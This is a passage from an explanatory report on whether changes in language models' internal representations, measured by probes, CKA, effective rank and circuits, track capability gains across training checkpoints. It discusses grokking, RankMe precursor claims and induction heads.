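# Do changes in a model's internal representations track changes in its capabilities during training?

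## What is compared: representations, checkpoints and benchmark scores

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Its weights, the adjustable numbers of the network, start out random. At each of many thousands of training steps, an optimiser measures how badly the network predicted each next token in a batch of text and shifts the weights slightly to lower that error. As the weights change, the model's scores on tests of arithmetic, reading or general knowledge go up, and the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to an answer change too. Researchers can measure both changes to test whether a reorganisation inside the network coincides with the arrival of a new skill, and the answer depends a good deal on which internal quantity and which test they choose.

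### Hidden states and checkpoints

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector for each input token, and each layer adds to that vector. The vector has 512 numbers in the smallest of the Pythia models described below and 5,120 in the largest. This report calls the vector at a given layer and token position a hidden state or a representation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state, h, by the unembedding matrix, W. The product Wh contains one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and tokens with larger logits are more probable.

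A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints partly so that they can resume after a crash, but researchers can also use them to run any test on the model as it was at, say, step 20,000. Naomi Saphra argued for this approach in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She wrote that researchers who look only at the finished network have trouble distinguishing structures it depends on from those left over from earlier in training. Like the human tailbone, a feature may have had a function early on and lost it.

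Such work needs checkpoints that outsiders can download, and for a long time there were few. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted two public checkpoints for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. Their own suite has 154 for each of 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They saved the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. They trained models of different sizes on the same text in the same order, so the order of the data can't explain a difference between two sizes. Running every checkpoint takes a lot of computation, however. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, covers all 154 for a Pythia model of 14 million weights but only 20 for the larger ones.

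The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI and the Apertus models from a group of Swiss public research institutions also come with intermediate checkpoints. The companies behind the strongest commercial models do not release theirs, so the public evidence on this question comes from much less capable models.

### Five ways to measure the inside of a model

The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects hidden states for labelled inputs, such as true and false sentences, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state. If the classifier works on new inputs, the label is decodable at that layer. Researchers report its success as accuracy or as AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Decodability is a weak property, because a label may be decodable even if no later layer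 uses it. To compare checkpoints, researchers can fit a new probe at each one, which tests whether the label is linearly decodable there, or fit a probe at one checkpoint and apply it to the others, which tests whether the label is still encoded along the same direction. They do not always report which method they used.

Probes need labels. Similarity measures do without them and compare the geometry of one checkpoint with that of another. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, starts from a table of how alike each pair of inputs is inside one network (for instance the dot product of their hidden states), builds the same table for a second network, and correlates the two tables. A popular relative is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing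 networks. Let X and Y hold the hidden states of two checkpoints on the same inputs, one row per input, with the mean of every column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of hidden states differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Kornblith and colleagues chose those two exemptions deliberately. An older index, canonical correlation analysis, stays the same under any invertible linear map, and they proved that an index with this property becomes useless once the vectors are at least as long as the number of inputs: it then gives the same value for any two representations of full rank.

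Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for 4,000 passes through the data and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at pairs of points across the run. The resulting maps show periods in which a layer stays similar. In some layers, though not all, these periods begin or end near the point where the network starts to memorise odd examples, or near the point where its training error reaches zero. CKA measures how much a layer changed, but other measurements are needed to show what changed and whether the change was useful.

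Effective rank describes a single checkpoint. Take the hidden states for many inputs and compute their covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue of that matrix is the variance along one principal direction. Divide every eigenvalue by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and set

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It is, roughly, the number of directions that the hidden states use. With four directions and equal shares of 0.25 the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is exactly 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 the entropy is about 0.17 and the effective rank about 1.2: there are still four directions, but nearly all the variation lies along one.

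*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses this form, applying it to the last token's hidden state at the last layer. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which gave the measure its name, used the singular values of the activation matrix instead. For centred data these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and the choice affects the result. In the lopsided example, the square roots give about 2.2 and the eigenvalues give 1.2. Garrido and colleagues wanted a way to choose among image models without labelled data. They found that a high rank was necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and they advise against comparing ranks across different training methods. Another measure, the spectral decay rate α, comes from fitting a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), to the eigenvalues in descending order,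 as *Logic Before Language* (2026) does. A larger α means a steeper drop and hence fewer directions in use. Neither measure captures what the directions encode, so a model could exchange the contents of two directions and keep the same rank.

Sparse features are an attempt to identify what a model's representations contain. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers try to name each direction, or feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it. Dictionaries trained separately on two checkpoints do not line up, which makes it hard to follow a feature through training. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both checkpoints at once, with a direction for each feature in each checkpoint, so the features are already matched. The analysis omits any part of the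 hidden states that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a feature's direction keeps moving after its meaning has settled, and that this can look like a real difference between two models.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example is the induction head. Attention heads move information between token positions, and an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, after A B C A B, it raises the probability of C. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling its parts and checking how the output changes. To follow it through training, they define a progress measure, a number that grows as the circuit forms. Barez and colleagues note that people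 usually derive this measure from the finished circuit and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. A mechanism that performed the computation halfway through training and then disappeared would therefore be easy to miss.

### Why no link is guaranteed

Some algebra on the model's last step shows how far the inside and the outside can come apart. The logits are Wh. Let Q be a rotation, that is, a matrix with QᵀQ = I. Replace every final hidden state h by Qh, and replace W by WQᵀ. The new logits are

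(WQᵀ)(Qh) = W(QᵀQ)h = Wh.

In two dimensions, suppose that h is (2, 1) and W is the identity matrix, so the logits are 2 and 1. A quarter turn takes h to (−1, 2). The compensating matrix reverses the rotation, so the logits are still 2 and 1. The rotation changes every activation vector, except any that lie on an axis of the rotation, without changing the outputs.

The opposite case is even simpler. Leave h alone and swap the two rows of W that belong to the tokens "yes" and "no". A model that answered every yes-or-no question correctly now gets every one wrong, while its hidden states on those questions are the same as before, down to the last digit. (This assumes that W is separate from the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, as it is in Pythia. Some models use one matrix for both.)

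The logits also stay the same if any invertible matrix A replaces Q and WA⁻¹ replaces WQᵀ, and this can change the representations more than a rotation does. For example, hidden states that vary equally in four directions have an effective rank of 4. Shrinking three of the directions by a factor of √97 (a little under 10) and enlarging the matching columns of W by the same factor leaves every logit unchanged. But the variance shares become 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the effective rank falls to 1.2. Most transformers have learned scale factors just before W, so training could in principle make exactly this change along the coordinate axes.

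The table sets out which measures change in each case.

| Measure | h rotated, W compensates | h stretched, W compensates | W changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted once and carried along | changes | changes | same |
| Probe refitted at each checkpoint | same | same | same |
| CKA, or a table of dot products | same | changes | same |
| Effective rank of the hidden states | same | changes | same |
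| Effective rank of W | same | changes | usually changes |
| Crosscoder features | same | can change | same |
| Circuit, judged by its effect on the output | same | same | changes |
| Benchmark score | same | same | changes |

Two entries need qualification. Stretching leaves a refitted probe unaffected only if the fitting procedure doesn't penalize large probe weights, and most procedures do. Swapping "yes" and "no" would not change the effective rank of W, the main quantity in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), because exchanging a matrix's rows doesn't change its singular values. The circuit measure is the only one that agrees with the benchmark score in all three columns, because it includes the output.

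Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general version for networks of two linear layers. They derived every setting of the weights that solves a task perfectly, then moved a network randomly through that set. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's answers never changed. Perfect solutions can differ so much that they could arrange the hidden states of one in the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they moved the activations for 1,024 images until these formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted class of every training image fixed.

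Networks can produce the same outputs with different internal representations, so a change in representations does not guarantee a change in capabilities. But there is some reason to think that ordinary training does not drift freely among these equivalent solutions. Braun and colleagues found that the perfect solutions least affected by random noise in the weights all share one table of similarities between inputs, which is fixed by the training data alone. Robustness to noisy inputs does not have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data. They suggest that training methods which favour small weights may push in the same direction. Kornblith and colleagues observed that image networks trained from different random starts ended up with similar large principal components, which would be unlikely if training could end in any equivalent arrangement with equal probability. Only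 measurements on checkpoints can show how often representations and capabilities change separately in a real training run.

### How a benchmark score can jump

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. The marking rule can make a steady improvement in capability look sudden.

The dispute over this began with comparisons of models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps in ability scores come mostly from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently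 of the others. If only an exact match counts as correct, the expected score is p^L. For ten-token answers, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the score only from 0.1% to 2.8%, which is barely visible on most graphs, but raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 raises it to 35%. Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

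A multiple-choice mark can jump when the model's probabilities change only slightly. On a question with two options, the mark goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and 1, barely changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. Some small models had seemed completely unable to do the task, because a short test cannot detect a success rate of one in a thousand. With more test questions, these models scored above chance. Among the hand-labelled cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.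 *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) formalizes the point for items that count as correct only if all of several answer fields are right. All this concerns models of different sizes, but it also applies to checkpoints, because p^L is the same whether p rose through size or through further training.

The marking rule does not explain every jump. Du and colleagues, whose work is discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that on certain tasks an ability appears once the pretraining loss falls below a particular value, even under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training. Barez and colleagues and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) both conclude that the marking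 rule accounts for some of the reported jumps, but that others remain when the metric is changed.

The marking rule most distorts claims about timing. Suppose p, the probability of getting each token right, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a training run, and some internal measure rises exactly in step with it. The internal measure is halfway up at the midpoint of training, but the exact-match score on ten-token answers reaches one half only when p is 0.93, 93% of the way through. On a graph, the internal change seems to precede the skill by more than two fifths of the run, even though the internal measure and p rose together. A claim that internal change comes first is therefore weak without a plot of p beside the score.

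### Four senses of "tracking"

To say that internal change tracks capability can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

*Same direction* is the loosest, requiring only that the internal measure rise or steadily fall while the score rises. This is easy to satisfy because many quantities drift one way during training, and a dozen checkpoints can hardly separate a shared drift from a real relation. The result can also depend on which part of training is examined. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) describes the largest activations in Pythia models as growing fast early on, peaking, and then slowly declining. If the score improved throughout, this measure would move with it at first and against it afterwards.

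*Same timing* requires that a jump, turn or plateau in one series coincide with one in the other, or precede it by a consistent interval. A shared drift alone will not produce this, so a match in timing is better evidence than a match in direction, but detecting it requires closely spaced checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models where researchers first described them. Pythia's schedule would place only one checkpoint in that window.

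*Same items* means that the internal change and the capability change occur on the same test questions. The averages of the two measures can rise together even when the internal change is concentrated on questions the model already answered correctly. To test for this kind of tracking, one records both measures for each question at two checkpoints and checks, for example, whether the right answer became decodable on the questions the model newly gets right.

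*Causal* tracking means that altering the internal structure alters the capability. Saphra is enthusiastic about studying checkpoints but is clear that observing a training run cannot establish causal tracking without an intervention. Disabling a component in a finished model shows that the skill depends on it at that checkpoint. Showing that the component's formation brought the skill about requires intervening during training, by making the component form earlier, later or not at all, and checking whether the skill's development changes accordingly. A causal link can also exist where the other three kinds of tracking fail, because a structure that a skill requires may be complete long before the skill appears, or may stay unchanged while the skill improves for other reasons.

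## Small transformers learning arithmetic: internal change before accuracy rises

The best-understood cases of internal change coming before a skill are in very small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers can work out exactly what such a network computes and can save hundreds of checkpoints. *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) reported the effect that started this line of work. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on equations such as a + b = c or a / b = c in arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes just before 13. They trained each network on some of the possible equations and tested it on the rest.

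With half of the division table in the training set, accuracy on the training equations came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking. They chose the settings of that run to emphasise the delay, and with larger training sets the two accuracies stay much closer together. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never grokked. They memorised the training equations but failed on the others, even when the training set contained 95% of the table.

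### How one network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The model receives a, b and an equals sign, and must predict c, the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113) for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which in this set-up was a single training step. They applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training loss keeps pushing it up.

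The network represents addition as rotation around a circle. Each number from 0 to 112 has a position on the circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adding two numbers means adding their angles.

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a vector, maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b to cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer after them multiply these values and combine the products: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
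3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights form cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.
4. The output weights add up these cosines for several frequencies, and the sum is the logit of c.

The last step matters because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. This network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five waves had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

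Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the trained network depends on little besides these frequencies.

They then turned the deletions into two progress measures that they could compute at any checkpoint. Both start with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the logits for all pairs as a sum of waves in a and b. For the restricted loss, they keep only the constant term and the terms for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies, then compute the loss. A low restricted loss means that the trigonometric algorithm gives right answers by itself. For the excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and compute the loss on the training pairs. A low excluded loss means that the network can answer its training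 questions from memory, without the algorithm.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network's performance on unseen pairs hardly changes while the algorithm forms inside it. The scoring rule cannot explain this plateau, because test loss is continuous and also stays flat. Performance probably stays flat because the memorised solution still contributes to the logits, but this contribution does not help on unseen pairs. The algorithm solves the task with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised solution, and the network's answers reflect the algorithm only after that. Without weight decay or another form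 of regularisation, the paper's networks did not grok on this task.

This is close to the strongest evidence possible that internal change comes before accuracy rises, but it relies on hindsight. The five key frequencies come from the finished network, so someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 wouldn't know which ones to keep. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no way to predict when the transition will happen.

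Not all internal measures change before accuracy does. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found that on modular arithmetic, most of the fall in the embedding matrix's effective rank can come after grokking. In one small feed-forward network, the rank was about 48 at grokking and later settled near 12. The lag was at least 10,000 steps, and its size depended on the architecture. Adding only layer normalisation to a transformer cut the share of the fall completed by grokking from 87% to 25%. So on the same family of tasks, restricted loss changes before accuracy, while embedding rank keeps changing long after accuracy has risen.

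### Eight tasks at six model sizes

Researchers can compute restricted loss only after they have reverse-engineered the network. A measure that worked on any task would be far more practical, and Billa (2026) tested five general measures in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*. The models were six transformers built like GPT-2, from 2 layers and 405,000 weights to 12 layers and 151 million. Each learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, reducing a number modulo a small prime, and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. Multiplication, for example, went from two one-digit numbers to two two-digit numbers. A program generated new examples throughout training, so the models could not start by memorising a small fixed training set, as models do in grokking.

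Billa saved 206 or 256 checkpoints for most runs, one every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps, and tested all 24 combinations of task and level on 1,000 examples each time. Billa counts a task as acquired at the first step where the model's accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. By this rule, the models acquired the task in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model. The smallest model never acquired two-digit multiplication, and the largest had not acquired it when Billa stopped its run at step 18,000 to save computation. The levels of one task are closely related, so Billa estimates that the number of independent observations is closer to 48.

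The 50% accuracy threshold is a poor test of whether a model has acquired two of the tasks. Parity has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. In two-digit comparison the numbers are rarely equal, so a model that always answers "less" scores about 49%. The three smallest models also scored about 49% at the last checkpoint before they counted as having acquired comparison. The main result concerns addition, modular reduction and multiplication, which don't have this problem.

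For each task, Billa ran 200 examples through the model and computed RankMe from the singular values of the final layer's hidden states. During the first 200 to 1,000 steps, RankMe fell steeply on every task in models of every size, reached a floor, and then recovered. After this fall, at the middle level of difficulty, the smallest model acquired addition at step 5,700, modular reduction at 6,500 and multiplication at 6,900, and the largest acquired them at steps 2,600, 3,500 and 3,400. The models usually acquired the five other tasks within 2,500 steps, and the larger models acquired many of them while RankMe was still falling.

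For modular reduction, the floor was about 2.0 at every model size. Billa suggests that this is the smallest number of dimensions the task requires, since a circle fits in two, but that seems doubtful. The models could not yet do the task when they were at the floor, so it can hardly be a property of their solution. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used ten directions, two for each of five frequencies. Billa's suggestion also doesn't explain why the floor for multiplication rose with model size.

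The other four measures describe the loss and its gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. Billa compared all five measures on the smallest model, using the eight combinations of hard task and level that the model acquired. A measure counts as a precursor if its characteristic turning point, such as the RankMe minimum, comes before acquisition.

| Measure | What it describes | Turned before acquisition | Quality of the signal |
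|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | dimensions that the hidden states use | 8 of 8 | clear fall and recovery |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | sharpest curvature of the loss around the current weights | 8 of 8 | swings widely between neighbouring checkpoints |
| Gradient covariance rank | variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | variety of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 | usually turns too late |
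| Local learning coefficient | complexity of the loss landscape near the current weights | no distinct turn | peaks near step 400, then declines |

RankMe's advantage is therefore its smoothness, since two of the other measures change before acquisition just as often. Across all six sizes and three random starts, its minimum preceded acquisition in 54 of 54 cases at the middle level of difficulty. The text gives 100% for every size, but an appendix table gives 89%, or eight of nine cases, for the 25-million and 85-million models. The exception may be one-digit multiplication, which these two models acquired by steps 900 and 500, during the collapse.

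The collapse was deepest near the output. In the 25-million-parameter model, at the minimum for modular reduction, RankMe was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. To test whether the collapse affects learning, Billa froze one layer of the smallest model for its first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to 33,500, and freezing the input layer brought it forward to 11,500. With another random start, freezing either layer delayed learning. The figure without freezing is also unstable, since the main results list step 7,500 for the same task and model size. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence, so the results show only a relation in timing.

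### Probes that find the answer early

A fall and recovery in dimensionality might be unrelated to arithmetic, so Billa fitted a new linear probe at every checkpoint to predict the correct next token from the final layer's hidden state. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the smallest model reversed five digits correctly 2% of the time, while the probe predicted the correct token 83% of the time. For multiplication, the figures were 44% and 76%. The same pattern appeared for all eight tasks at the five model sizes that had probes.

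Part of this gap comes from scoring the model on exact matches but the probe on individual tokens. Most products at this level have three digits. If each token had an independent 76% chance of being right, all three would be right 0.76³ = 44% of the time, which matches the model's own score. So for multiplication, the probe may have found nothing that the model wasn't already using. For reversal, the same calculation gives 0.83⁵ = 39%, far above the model's 2%. But these comparisons come from the last checkpoint before acquisition, which for reversal is only 100 steps earlier. Scoring the model's own answers token by token, on the same examples as the probe, would be the direct control.

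A probe can also compute the answer itself. If the hidden state preserves enough of the input, the probe may learn the step from question to answer that the model has not learned. Billa acknowledges this problem, and on the comparison task the probes scored well even on models with random weights, which had no learned skill to detect. One control is to fit the same probe to an untrained model and count only the improvement over that baseline. Another is to train the probe on shuffled labels to measure how much it can memorize. Billa reports that for addition, multiplication and sorting in the smallest model, the improvement was 3 to 11 times larger in the deeper layer than in the shallower one. Because this is a gain during training, the probe's own abilities do not easily explain it, but it remains unclear whether the model uses the information.

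The choice of output measure affects the RankMe result even more. Billa also recorded the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and repeated the timing comparison using points on that curve instead of 50% accuracy. In every hard task, at all five model sizes compared, the log-probability made a quarter of its eventual gain before RankMe reached its minimum. RankMe reached its minimum before the halfway point in every case for the smallest model, but in only 33% of cases for the 7-million and 25-million-parameter models and 22% for the 85-million-parameter model.

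Billa replies that accuracy is still between 0 and 15% at the halfway point, so nobody would say the model can do the task. That is fair, and some of the early gain is presumably trivial, such as learning that answers to sums consist of digits. But the model's outputs were already improving during the collapse, and only good performance reliably came after it, so the claim that geometry changes first and behaviour follows is too strong.

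### One hard task in Pythia

Billa then ran the RankMe analysis on three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. On all seven sets of prompts, including subject-verb agreement, factual recall and simple arithmetic, RankMe fell by 50 to 90% and reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256. It then partly recovered, though its course over the rest of pretraining is more complicated. The change in RankMe did not come before the gain in skill on any of the seven sets. Billa had expected this, because the prompts are easy for the two larger models.

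To find a hard task, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose logical deduction, puzzles about putting objects in order, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model learned it late. Its accuracy was 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the last checkpoint. RankMe on these prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports that the recovery came roughly 49,000 steps before the rise in accuracy, which matches the gap between the recovery and the 24% score. The gap would be about 142,000 steps if measured to 50% accuracy, as it was for the small models.

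The 410-million-parameter model went through the same collapse on the same prompts, also at step 32 and to a similar minimum (6.8, compared with 7.8 in the larger model). But it never learned logical deduction, and its accuracy on that task peaked at 28% before dropping to 4%.

### Early signs and false alarms

The precursor rate of 100% is the share of acquired skills that the collapse preceded. Someone monitoring a training run needs to know the share of collapses that a skill follows, which requires including skills the model never acquires. Billa left two-digit multiplication in the smallest model out of the rate because the model did not acquire it, yet the collapse occurred on every task at every size. Because the collapse happens in every run, its occurrence cannot show which runs will succeed, however early it comes.

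The split into hard and easy tasks has a related weakness. Billa sorted the tasks by when the models acquired them, so the easy tasks are those learned during or shortly after the collapse, and the hard ones are those that took thousands of steps. This sorting almost guarantees that the collapse, like any other event in the first 1,000 steps, comes before the models learn the hard tasks. The learning-rate warm-up, when the optimiser gradually increases its step size, ended at step 1,000 in every run, so it also came before the hard tasks were learned. A fairer test would grade difficulty before training, for instance by the number of carries in an addition, and vary the length of the warm-up to see whether the timing of the collapse changes too.

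Billa claims only that RankMe indicates whether a capability is coming, not when. The depth of the floor separated hard tasks from easy ones in 93% of comparisons, but among the hard tasks it was no better than chance at predicting the order in which they were learned. Given the two failures, even Billa's limited claim goes beyond the evidence.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how many hidden units in a small transformer synchronise on the same mathematical component of the task (a frequency, in modular arithmetic). An earlier version of the paper presented this synchronisation as a causal precursor of grokking and a way to predict it, but the revised version withdraws both claims. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set first, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by more than synchronisation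 did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will precede grokking, so synchronisation's lead alone is little evidence about the circuit. The time of synchronisation also predicted the time of grokking poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across nine tasks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Sivasankar also shows how much the baseline matters. On one task, the 95th percentile of the synchronisation measure was 0.08 for random noise and 0.40 for 200 untrained networks. The untrained networks scored higher because averaging a network's activations over inputs with the same answer creates some structure before any learning. A score above the noise threshold therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

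When researchers count false alarms, they sometimes find many. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested an alarm on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. A sensitive setting caught all 5, with a lead of 1,774 steps, but also went off in 11 of the other 12. A stricter setting cut the false alarms to 3 but caught only 2 of the 5. These rates are rough because there were so few runs, but reporting only the sensitive setting's detections and lead would have made the alarm look excellent.

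*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to include the missing controls. The skill was the copying that induction heads perform. The early sign was the formation of a previous-token head, an attention head that looks one token back and that induction heads depend on. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random starts, on an artificial language. They acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The head formed about 975 steps earlier, and the order in which it formed across the runs matched the order of acquisition almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). Unlike the timing of the RankMe collapse, the timing of the head's formation varied between runs and helped predict when each run would acquire the skill. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

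Howe also trained models that could not learn the skill. Ten trained on a version of the language without repetition, which leaves nothing for induction to learn from, and five had a single layer, which is too few for an induction head. The alarm never went off in any of them. Howe then changed the language so that attending to the previous token also helped with ordinary prediction. The previous-token head now formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, and the alarm was wrong every time. Howe removed the false alarms in both languages by sounding the alarm only if the model's behaviour had also begun to improve slightly, but this meant the early sign was no longer purely internal.

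Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the interval between the head appearing and the skill arriving about 2.3 times as long, so a forecast based on a fixed delay of 975 steps would have failed. A proportional rule, which put the skill's arrival at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign appeared, worked better. Howe fixed a forecast for a new configuration in advance, and all five runs fell within it. These results come from a single author and cover one skill with a known mechanism in tiny models.

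Knowing a model's internal mechanism does not guarantee knowing how capable it is, either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined transformers that must combine two facts by first finding an intermediate entity. Grokked and non-grokked models followed the same internal path through that entity. Grokking connected more of the memorised facts to this existing path.

Billa reports no runs in which the model was prevented from learning a skill. One could train the same models with random numbers in place of the correct products and measure RankMe on multiplication prompts, which would take little compute at these model sizes. If RankMe still collapses and recovers in the first 1,000 steps, the collapse is a feature of early training and not evidence about whether the model is learning multiplication.

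## In-context learning: attention heads that form with the skill and are later replaced

The copying skill that Howe forecast in tiny transformers also appears in ordinary language models, where researchers have linked it to a much broader ability called in-context learning. A model learns in context when it uses earlier text in its input to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a capable model continues with "Nairobi". The Anthropic study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size.

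### How an induction head completes a sequence

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, compares it with a key vector at each earlier position, and copies information from the positions where the two match. After the tokens "red fox met red", the next token should be "fox" if the text is repeating itself. A transformer can find it in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The hidden state at "fox" now encodes both "fox" and "comes after red".
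2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "red" computes a query that matches keys encoding "comes after red". The only match is at "fox".
3. The head copies "fox" from that position, which raises the logit of "fox" as the next token.

A standard one-layer transformer can't do this, because step 2 needs the output of step 1. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in the training text, so researchers use random tokens to find induction heads. They show the model a random sequence twice and record how much attention each head places on the token that induction would predict next. This number is the head's prefix-matching score, or induction score.

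### Heads, score and loss change together

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. For each small model, with one to six layers, they saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps. For the larger ones, which went up to 13 billion weights, they had about 15. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at two places in a text:

score = (loss on the 50th token) − (loss on the 500th token),

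averaged over many texts. (They write it with the opposite sign.) The more a model benefits from the extra context, the larger the difference.

In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The rise happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss briefly fell faster. The one-layer models showed none of these changes.

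The heads form at the same time as the skill improves, and predictions on individual tokens suggest that the models improve on the tokens these heads would help predict. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models improved mainly on sequences that had already occurred. They became much better at completing "the Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the family. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would make them, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

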